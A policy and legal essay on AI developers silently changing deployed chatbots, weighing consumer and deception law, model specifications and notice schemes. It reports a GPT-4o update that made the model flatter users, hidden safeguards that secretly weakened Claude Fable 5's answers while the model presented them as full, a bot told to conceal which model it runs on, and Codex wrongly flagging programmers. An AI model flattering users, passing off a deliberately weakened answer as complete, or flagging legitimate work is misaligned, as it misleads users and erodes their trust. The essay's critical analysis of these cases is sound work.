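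Most disputes would probably depend on whether the harm was minor. The test is objective and based on the service's purpose and normal quality, so a subscriber's disappointment is not enough. If the tenant pays €20 a month and the model now misses clause 22, that one wrong answer proves little. A measured drop in accuracy across many leases would be better evidence, but few consumers could afford to collect it.

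Consumers do not have the right to leave if the provider lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still conforms. OpenAI did something like this when it restored GPT-4o for paying users after launching GPT-5. This exception can also give providers a reason to offer settings, such as reasoning effort, that users can change back.

Accidents come under a different part of the directive. Anthropic did not choose to send Claude requests to the wrong servers, so a consumer's remedies would depend on whether the faulty service still conformed. If it did not, the consumer could demand a repair. If the repair failed, the consumer could demand a lower price or, for a more serious fault, end the contract.

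Under section 40 of the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, when a trader has reserved the right to modify digital content, the modified version must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. The trader may improve or add features. The section does not require traders to announce changes, and it gives consumers no special right to leave. Under a separate part of the act, a contract term may be unfair if it lets a trader change a product's characteristics without a valid reason. It is uncertain whether a chatbot subscription is digital content, a service, or a mixture of both, and different standards apply to each.

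### The right to make changes in providers' terms

OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use allow it to update its services for reasons including legal requirements, safety, new technology and ordinary product development. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm users. Anthropic's 2024 consumer terms allowed it to modify its services at any time without notice, unless a separate agreement said otherwise.

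In the EU, such clauses can satisfy only the first condition of Article 19, so a provider that reserves the right to make changes still has to tell consumers about them. "Ordinary product development" may also be too vague to be a valid reason, because it could justify nearly anything. The directive's introduction gives narrower examples, such as adapting a service to a new technical environment or to more users. Anthropic could cite growth in users for a change that saves computing power, but it denied that a shortage of computing power was behind its lower effort setting.

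Businesses that use an API don't have these consumer rights and depend mainly on their contracts. For them, the promises about snapshots matter more than general terms. If Anthropic changed the weights behind an existing identifier, a customer could argue that Anthropic's promise not to do so was part of the agreement, but the outcome would depend on whether the contract incorporated or excluded the documentation.

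### Deception law and lawsuits in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Since 1983, its policy has been to ask whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but they can sue under similar laws in many states.

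A product name is a kind of statement, but it is unclear how much a company promises by using one. Users who picked GPT-4o from a menu in September 2025 had fairly good reason to think GPT-4o would answer. Someone who picked "GPT-5" and got a different mixture of GPT-5 models each month would have a weaker claim, since OpenAI had said that a router chose among them.

The closest precedent is a class action over Apple software updates that slowed iPhones with aging batteries. In 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle the case. It denied wrongdoing and said the updates prevented sudden shutdowns. As with safety routing, the company had a legitimate reason for the change, but users complained that it had not properly told them. A settlement does not bind other courts, and a phone's speed is much easier to measure than the quality of a chatbot's advice.

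Two proposed class actions from June 2026 involve related complaints. In one, users accuse the AI company Perplexity of selling fixed-term subscriptions and then sharply reducing the services partway through the term without notice (Law360, *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*). In the other, subscribers allege that Anthropic's Max plans provide much less than the advertised five or 20 times the usage of cheaper plans (Law360, *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*).

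Neither suit is about which model answered. In September, Anthropic asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the usage case, arguing that the subscribers were ignoring what it had actually promised, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. A company sued for switching models could similarly argue that it sold access to a product called GPT-5 and never promised particular weights. OpenAI's US terms also require private arbitration for most disputes and bar class actions, which makes a public ruling less likely.

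### Approving changes in advance

US regulators have a method for handling medical AI that changes after approval. Normally, a manufacturer must get new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without seeking new clearance.

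FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes each intended modification. The second, the protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what results the update must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

Suppose a company sells software that finds broken bones in X-rays. Under its plan, the company can retrain the model on images from new scanners and release the new version if it finds at least 92% of fractures in a fixed set of test images and raises false alarms in no more than 10% of healthy patients. The company can release a version that scores 94% and 8%, but not one that scores 96% and 13%, even though the latter finds more fractures. If a version also looks for tumors, the company must file a new application regardless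 of the scores, because the plan did not include that use. The guidance also recommends telling users about the plan and the updates made under it.

An approved plan of this kind would have addressed a weakness in the GPT-4o launch by requiring OpenAI to choose its tests and passing scores beforehand and to assess its changes together as well as separately. But someone would still have had to think of testing for sycophancy, and it is harder to anticipate what to test in a chatbot because it has far more uses than an X-ray program. The US also has no general system for approving chatbots before release, so developers have no approval to attach a plan to.

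The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems similarly. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. The 2026 amendment postponed these rules until December 2027.

### Four changes under the current rules

In the table, each change is assumed to happen in December 2026 to a model that the laws cover. From January 2027, the RAISE Act would give roughly the same results as SB 53.

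| Change | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | EU consumer law | US deception law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model (GPT-4o, April 2025) | Same model. Update the documentation; report to the AI Office before release only if the change undermines the risk assessment | Public report if the modification is "substantial." **Untested** | Clear notice; advance notice and a right to leave if the harm is more than minor. **Untested** | Illegal if the company's statements or silence misled users about something material. **Untested** |
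| Safety routing (ChatGPT, September 2025) | No new model. Updated report if the new arrangement undermines the risk assessment. **Untested** | Probably nothing, since no model changed. **Untested** | Safety is a plausible valid reason, but users still need clear notice. **Untested** | Stronger claim if the menu implied that the chosen model would answer. **Untested** |
| Lower default effort (Claude Code, March 2026) | Probably nothing, since less computing rarely adds risk | Probably nothing | Clear notice; little right to leave if users can restore the old setting for free. **Untested** | Weak claim, because Anthropic announced the change |
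| Hidden weakening (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) | Describe the safeguard to the AI Office if it addresses a systemic risk; the public summary may omit details | Report on the new model, with no clear duty to describe the limits. **Untested** | Depends on whether the service matched Anthropic's public statements. **Untested** | Strongest claim of the four, because the launch announcement left out the limits. **Untested** |

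Article 19 fits the hidden limits poorly because Fable 5 had them from launch. A customer who subscribed after the launch never had an unrestricted version for Anthropic to modify, and would have to rely on the launch announcement's claims about the model's performance. Anthropic could answer that its system card disclosed the limits, though US regulators generally do not accept that details in a long document correct a misleading headline claim. Many of the people affected probably also worked for AI companies, so European consumer law would not have protected them.

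## Whether a published specification constrains silent changes

The law lets developers decide how to announce most changes, so users depend heavily on what the companies promise in their own documents. OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution both contain honesty rules that are relevant to silent changes, but most of these rules govern how the model behaves rather than what the company may do to it.

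### What the two documents cover

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) makes one promise that comes close to covering silent changes. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it commits to "further transparency" when it adapts a model's behavior in significant ways, for example through system messages or because of local laws. The promise does not cover the API, and OpenAI does not define "significant" or specify when and where it will tell users.

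None of the commitments in the document's overview mentions routers, fallbacks or new weights. OpenAI does acknowledge that a model's input can change unseen. It may add system messages to API requests without the developer's knowledge, and ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, possibly without the user noticing.

The rules for the model are more detailed. A model may normally tell users which model family it belongs to, but should keep the exact text of its instructions private. Unless hidden instructions are marked confidential, the model must not quietly apply them when they materially change an answer in a way that would mislead the user. In OpenAI's example, a developer has restricted the model to metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometers.

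The rule "Do not lie" also covers withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding, but explicit instructions can override it. In OpenAI's example, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this. If a user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4, OpenAI approves of Fred replying that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says customization should never override rules of this rank, except to comply with the law.

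OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes mention principles for teenagers and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits," but no rule on routing or updates. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a general reason for such gaps: the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product."

Anthropic describes *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) as the final authority on its vision for Claude. The document is stricter than the Model Spec about identity. Claude may decline to reveal which model a product runs on, but it should not deny being Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should also be open about declining to help with something, and passing off a watered-down answer as a full one is dishonest.

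Anthropic also promises to be open, for example in system cards, about how Claude's behavior departs from the company's intentions. That promise does not cover an update that behaves as Anthropic intends, however much it differs from the previous version. The constitution makes it Claude's first priority not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including Anthropic's decisions to retrain or withdraw it, so the company remains free to change the model.

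### If every model follows the specification

When OpenAI began moving emotional messages away from GPT-4o, Nick Turley defended the practice by its goal of answers "aligned with our Model Spec," as Willison recorded. To get from that goal to the conclusion that users need not know which model answered, two premises are necessary:

1. The specification covers everything about an answer that users are entitled to expect.
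2. Every model that might answer follows the specification.

If both are true, a switch does not deprive users of anything OpenAI owed them. Turley did not claim this much, since he said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

The argument has some merit. OpenAI leaves training recipes out of the Model Spec because they can change while the desired behavior stays the same. Few users would want a message each time a company moved a model to another data center. Routing can also bring answers closer to the specification. In adherence tests published in March 2026, OpenAI found that the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking complied with it distinctly better than GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant. A distressed user whom ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to a reasoning model in September 2025 was therefore probably more likely to get an answer that followed the specification.

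Models do not always follow their developers' published specifications. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and OpenAI acknowledged a week later that its Model Spec "explicitly discourages" this behavior. OpenAI now describes the Spec as partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and says that training sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong behavior. Its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on its own compliance tests. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about behavior and found compliance gaps of up to 20% between providers. In one case, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees to a user, although the rule was to be "rationally optimistic."

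A defender could reply that the replacement doesn't have to be perfect, only as compliant as the original. But equal scores do not guarantee equal treatment. Suppose two models each comply in 87% of test scenarios and their failures are unrelated. In

2 × 0.87 × 0.13 ≈ 23%

of the scenarios, one model complies and the other doesn't. If a user's questions are mostly of that kind, it matters a great deal which model answers.

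It is also unclear which edition of a specification the models have to follow. Under the Model Spec, a model follows only the edition it was trained on. The October 2025 edition added a section on supporting users' ties to other people. A router could send one message from a lonely user to a model trained on that section and the next to an older model, and each would be correctly following its own edition.

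The first premise is even weaker. OpenAI puts as many of its instructions as it can at the lowest level of authority, where context alone can override them. These include much of the guidance on tone and style, which people missed when GPT-4o disappeared. The Spec also includes an instruction to avoid mistakes, but it sets no required level of skill. A small fallback model could be honest, polite and candid about its uncertainty, and still miss clause 22 of the tenant's lease.

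The argument works best for changes that don't affect the answers, such as a move between identical chips. Users noticed the safety routing within weeks.

### When secrecy makes a safeguard narrower

Anthropic's defense of the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 can also be set out as premises:

1. If people can see when a safeguard acts, they can reword a request until it no longer does.
2. To withstand this, a visible safeguard has to catch more requests, including harmless ones.
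3. Those extra interventions do more harm than a smaller number of hidden ones.

The first two are plausible, and OpenAI reasons similarly about confidential instructions. Even a refusal reveals a little information, so someone who keeps guessing could eventually reconstruct the whole text. The Model Spec therefore allows a model to lie, as a last resort, to protect instructions explicitly marked confidential. OpenAI expects such lies to be extremely rare in normal use because they typically require a user who is trying to trick the model. Fable 5's limits, by contrast, applied to anyone whose request was on a restricted subject.

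The third premise depends on losses to users that Anthropic did not publish. Suppose that out of a million requests, a hidden safeguard alters 300, the 0.03% that Anthropic estimated, while a visible one diverts 3,000. Suppose also that each diversion takes an hour of the user's time, and that half of the hidden alterations produce a bad answer that someone later has to track down. Users then lose 3,000 hours to the visible safeguard, and they lose more to the hidden one if each of its 150 bad answers takes over 20 hours to trace. That could easily happen when an engineer blames a failed training run on their own method. If the hidden safeguard made answers only slightly worse, users would lose less time, but it would also provide less protection.

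The harm can include false findings as well as lost time. A researcher who uses Fable 5 to program two training methods might get weakened code for one of them and publish the finding that the method doesn't work. Other researchers would have no record that could help them discover the mistake.

Secrecy also prevents users from appealing or going elsewhere. When Codex wrongly flagged programmers in 2026, those who found out could verify their identity, complain or use another company's model. Goldman wrote that critics basically expected a tool to either do what it is asked or tell the user it won't. Without complaints from affected users, the developer also loses its best evidence about false positives. Anthropic believed its hidden limits produced very few false positives, but the users best placed to correct that belief did not know they were affected.

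As a compromise, the developer could wait 30 days before telling a customer which answers a safeguard had altered. Attackers could still submit 50 versions of a request at once and wait for the results, but they could not adjust their wording every few seconds. A researcher might learn of the altered answers in time to repeat the work before publishing it. Anthropic instead chose immediate notice and accepted more false positives.

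### A rule against deception and a weakened answer

Whether the hidden limits broke the constitution's honesty rule depends partly on how they worked. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 for training code and Claude adds, "This is the best version I can write." If Anthropic has inserted an instruction to keep the answer vague, Claude can see that instruction and breaks the rule by presenting a watered-down answer as a full one.

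If a steering vector has weakened the answer, Claude may have no way of knowing. Its remark is then false but not a lie, so Claude has kept the rule. The engineer still has a false belief, and Anthropic is responsible for it because it intended the engineer not to notice the change.

Anthropic could answer that it had described the limits in the system card. That is a good defense against the charge of concealing the policy, but not against the charge of misleading the engineer about this answer.

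A rule against deception would restrict the developer as well as the model if "assistant" meant the whole product. OpenAI defines "assistant" as the entity that the user interacts with and treats it as roughly the same thing as the model, but the two are different in a product with a router and steering software. If the whole product is the assistant, a secretly weakened answer withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding, which the Model Spec counts as lying by omission. The developer would have to adopt this broader definition explicitly, since both documents are mainly about how the model should act.

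### Changes too small to announce

A more practical argument for silence is that developers change their products constantly, and announcing every change would bury the ones that matter. Developers clearly do make frequent changes. In early 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.2's thinking times three times within four weeks, and it makes such adjustments periodically. If it emailed every subscriber each time, most would soon stop reading the emails.

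A developer's belief that a change is small does not justify leaving it unannounced. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and later listed as one of its lessons that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

Developers could instead grade notices by measured effect. Before an update, the company runs a fixed set of questions twice on the old version and once on the new one. If D is the share of questions on which two runs give different results, the effect of the update is

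E = D(old, new) − D(old, old).

If 12% of results change after the update and 5% change between two runs of the old version, E is the difference, 7 percentage points. Counting changed results is better than comparing average scores because improvements and failures can cancel out in an average, as they largely did for GPT-4 on medical questions in 2023.

The company could then log every change, show a notice in the app when E exceeds 5%, and email users in advance when it exceeds 15%. These thresholds are arbitrary, but publishing them would stop the company from deciding case by case how much notice to give. OpenAI varies the amount of notice without a published scale. *GPT-5.6 August update* is a full safety report on new versions under an existing name, and it includes the company's first dedicated tests for users under 18. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 got a one-sentence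 release note about its follow-up tone and teaser phrases.

A general score would miss changes aimed at a narrow subject. Limits that affect 0.03% of requests might not affect any of 1,000 ordinary test questions. A developer that deliberately weakens answers on some subject should therefore announce the change, whatever the value of E.

### Fuller's requirements

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king who fails to make law in eight ways, each corresponding to a requirement. Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable. They should apply to the future, and officials should follow them. People cannot plan their lives around rules that are secret, that change every week or that the authorities ignore.

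People rely on a model specification much as they rely on a law, although it isn't one, and the company that writes it also applies it and judges the results. OpenAI likens its Model Spec to a written constitution supplemented by case law, and argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit."

A published specification constrains silent changes to its text. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their specifications for anyone to reuse, Anthropic under the license announced in *Claude's new constitution*. OpenAI keeps some detailed policies private but says the public text is fully consistent with its intentions. The larger gap is in what the text covers. OpenAI could cut ChatGPT's thinking time or change its fallback model without editing the Model Spec, which has no rule on either.

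The Model Spec is less stable than a constitution. OpenAI's release notes list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, all public and dated. Frequent revision is reasonable while the technology changes this fast, but users also need to know which edition applies to the model they are using, and OpenAI could state that in one line of each release note.

Fuller's requirement that officials follow the announced rules is the hardest to meet. When training accidentally produces behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behavior or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the rule was bad, but a rule does little to constrain a company that can always rewrite it after breaking it. A stricter policy would apply the new wording only from its publication date and record the earlier breach.

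Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organization GovAI, recommends that developers describe how they make models follow their specifications and report how well they succeed. OpenAI has partly done this by releasing Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as much of its specification as possible. To constrain silent changes, OpenAI would have to run such tests on every update and on the mixture of models that the router serves, then publish the scores with the release note. Outsiders could repeat the tests on models in the API, as *SpecEval* did with its own tests.

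A specification that bound the company that wrote it would also need to include promises about the company's own conduct. The Model Spec already contains a few, such as OpenAI's promise never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. Anthropic's promise not to change the weights behind an API identifier has the same form, though it appears in the technical documentation. Such promises work best when they name a specific act. A single unlabeled answer could break a promise to label every answer that comes from a model the user did not select, whereas a promise of transparency about "significant" changes lets the company decide which changes are significant.

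### What four kinds of notice would cost and reveal

| Proposal | Main cost | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change log that covers routers | Staff time; competitors learn how the company divides its traffic | Shifts in how often each model answers | Which model wrote a particular answer |
| Label on every response | Attackers learn when a safeguard acts | A router's or fallback's effect on that answer | New versions, if the label gives only a product name |
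| Pinned versions in apps | Computing power for old models; known faults last longer | Differences between versions, for users who compare them | Changes to prompts and routers, unless the company fixes those too |
| Notice periods | Slower improvements | Planned changes, in time to save answers for comparison | Accidents |

A change log takes little work, and much of the format already exists. OpenAI tags entries in its API changelog with the models and interfaces they affect. For ChatGPT's router, it could publish the weekly share of messages that each model answered on each subscription plan. Such figures would have shown the effect of ending automatic reasoning for free users in December 2025, without helping attackers much.

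Labels reveal the most for their cost. A 50-byte label on a billion answers takes up 50 gigabytes, trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and Codex's logs show that its systems can already record which model answered. The label should name the snapshot as well as the product, because a label that read "GPT-4o" would have been the same before and after the update that made the model more flattering. Adding the reasoning effort and a version number for the system prompt would cover most of the deliberate changes since 2023. For safeguards that work only if attackers can't tell when they act, delayed notice may be the best available option instead of a label.

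Pinned versions are the most expensive because chips run most efficiently when they handle many requests at once, and a version with few users receives too few. Judging by Cai and colleagues' speed tests of Llama 3 8B, such a version could cost about eight times as much per token. OpenAI gave limited usage as its reason for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. Keeping only the previous version for a month would cost much less than keeping every version, and users could still compare old and new answers. The company would need the right to withdraw a harmful version early, since a pinned copy of the April 2025 GPT-4o would have kept praising users' bad ideas.

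OpenAI already gives notice before retiring models. It gave ChatGPT users 90 days' warning for o3 and 30 for GPT-4.5. But when it changed the model behind the name GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it announced the update only as the rollout began, so users had no warning. With two weeks' notice, a tenants' advice service could save ChatGPT's answers to 50 standard questions about leases and repeat the questions after the update. Urgent safety repairs could not wait that long, so the company would have to explain those changes afterwards.
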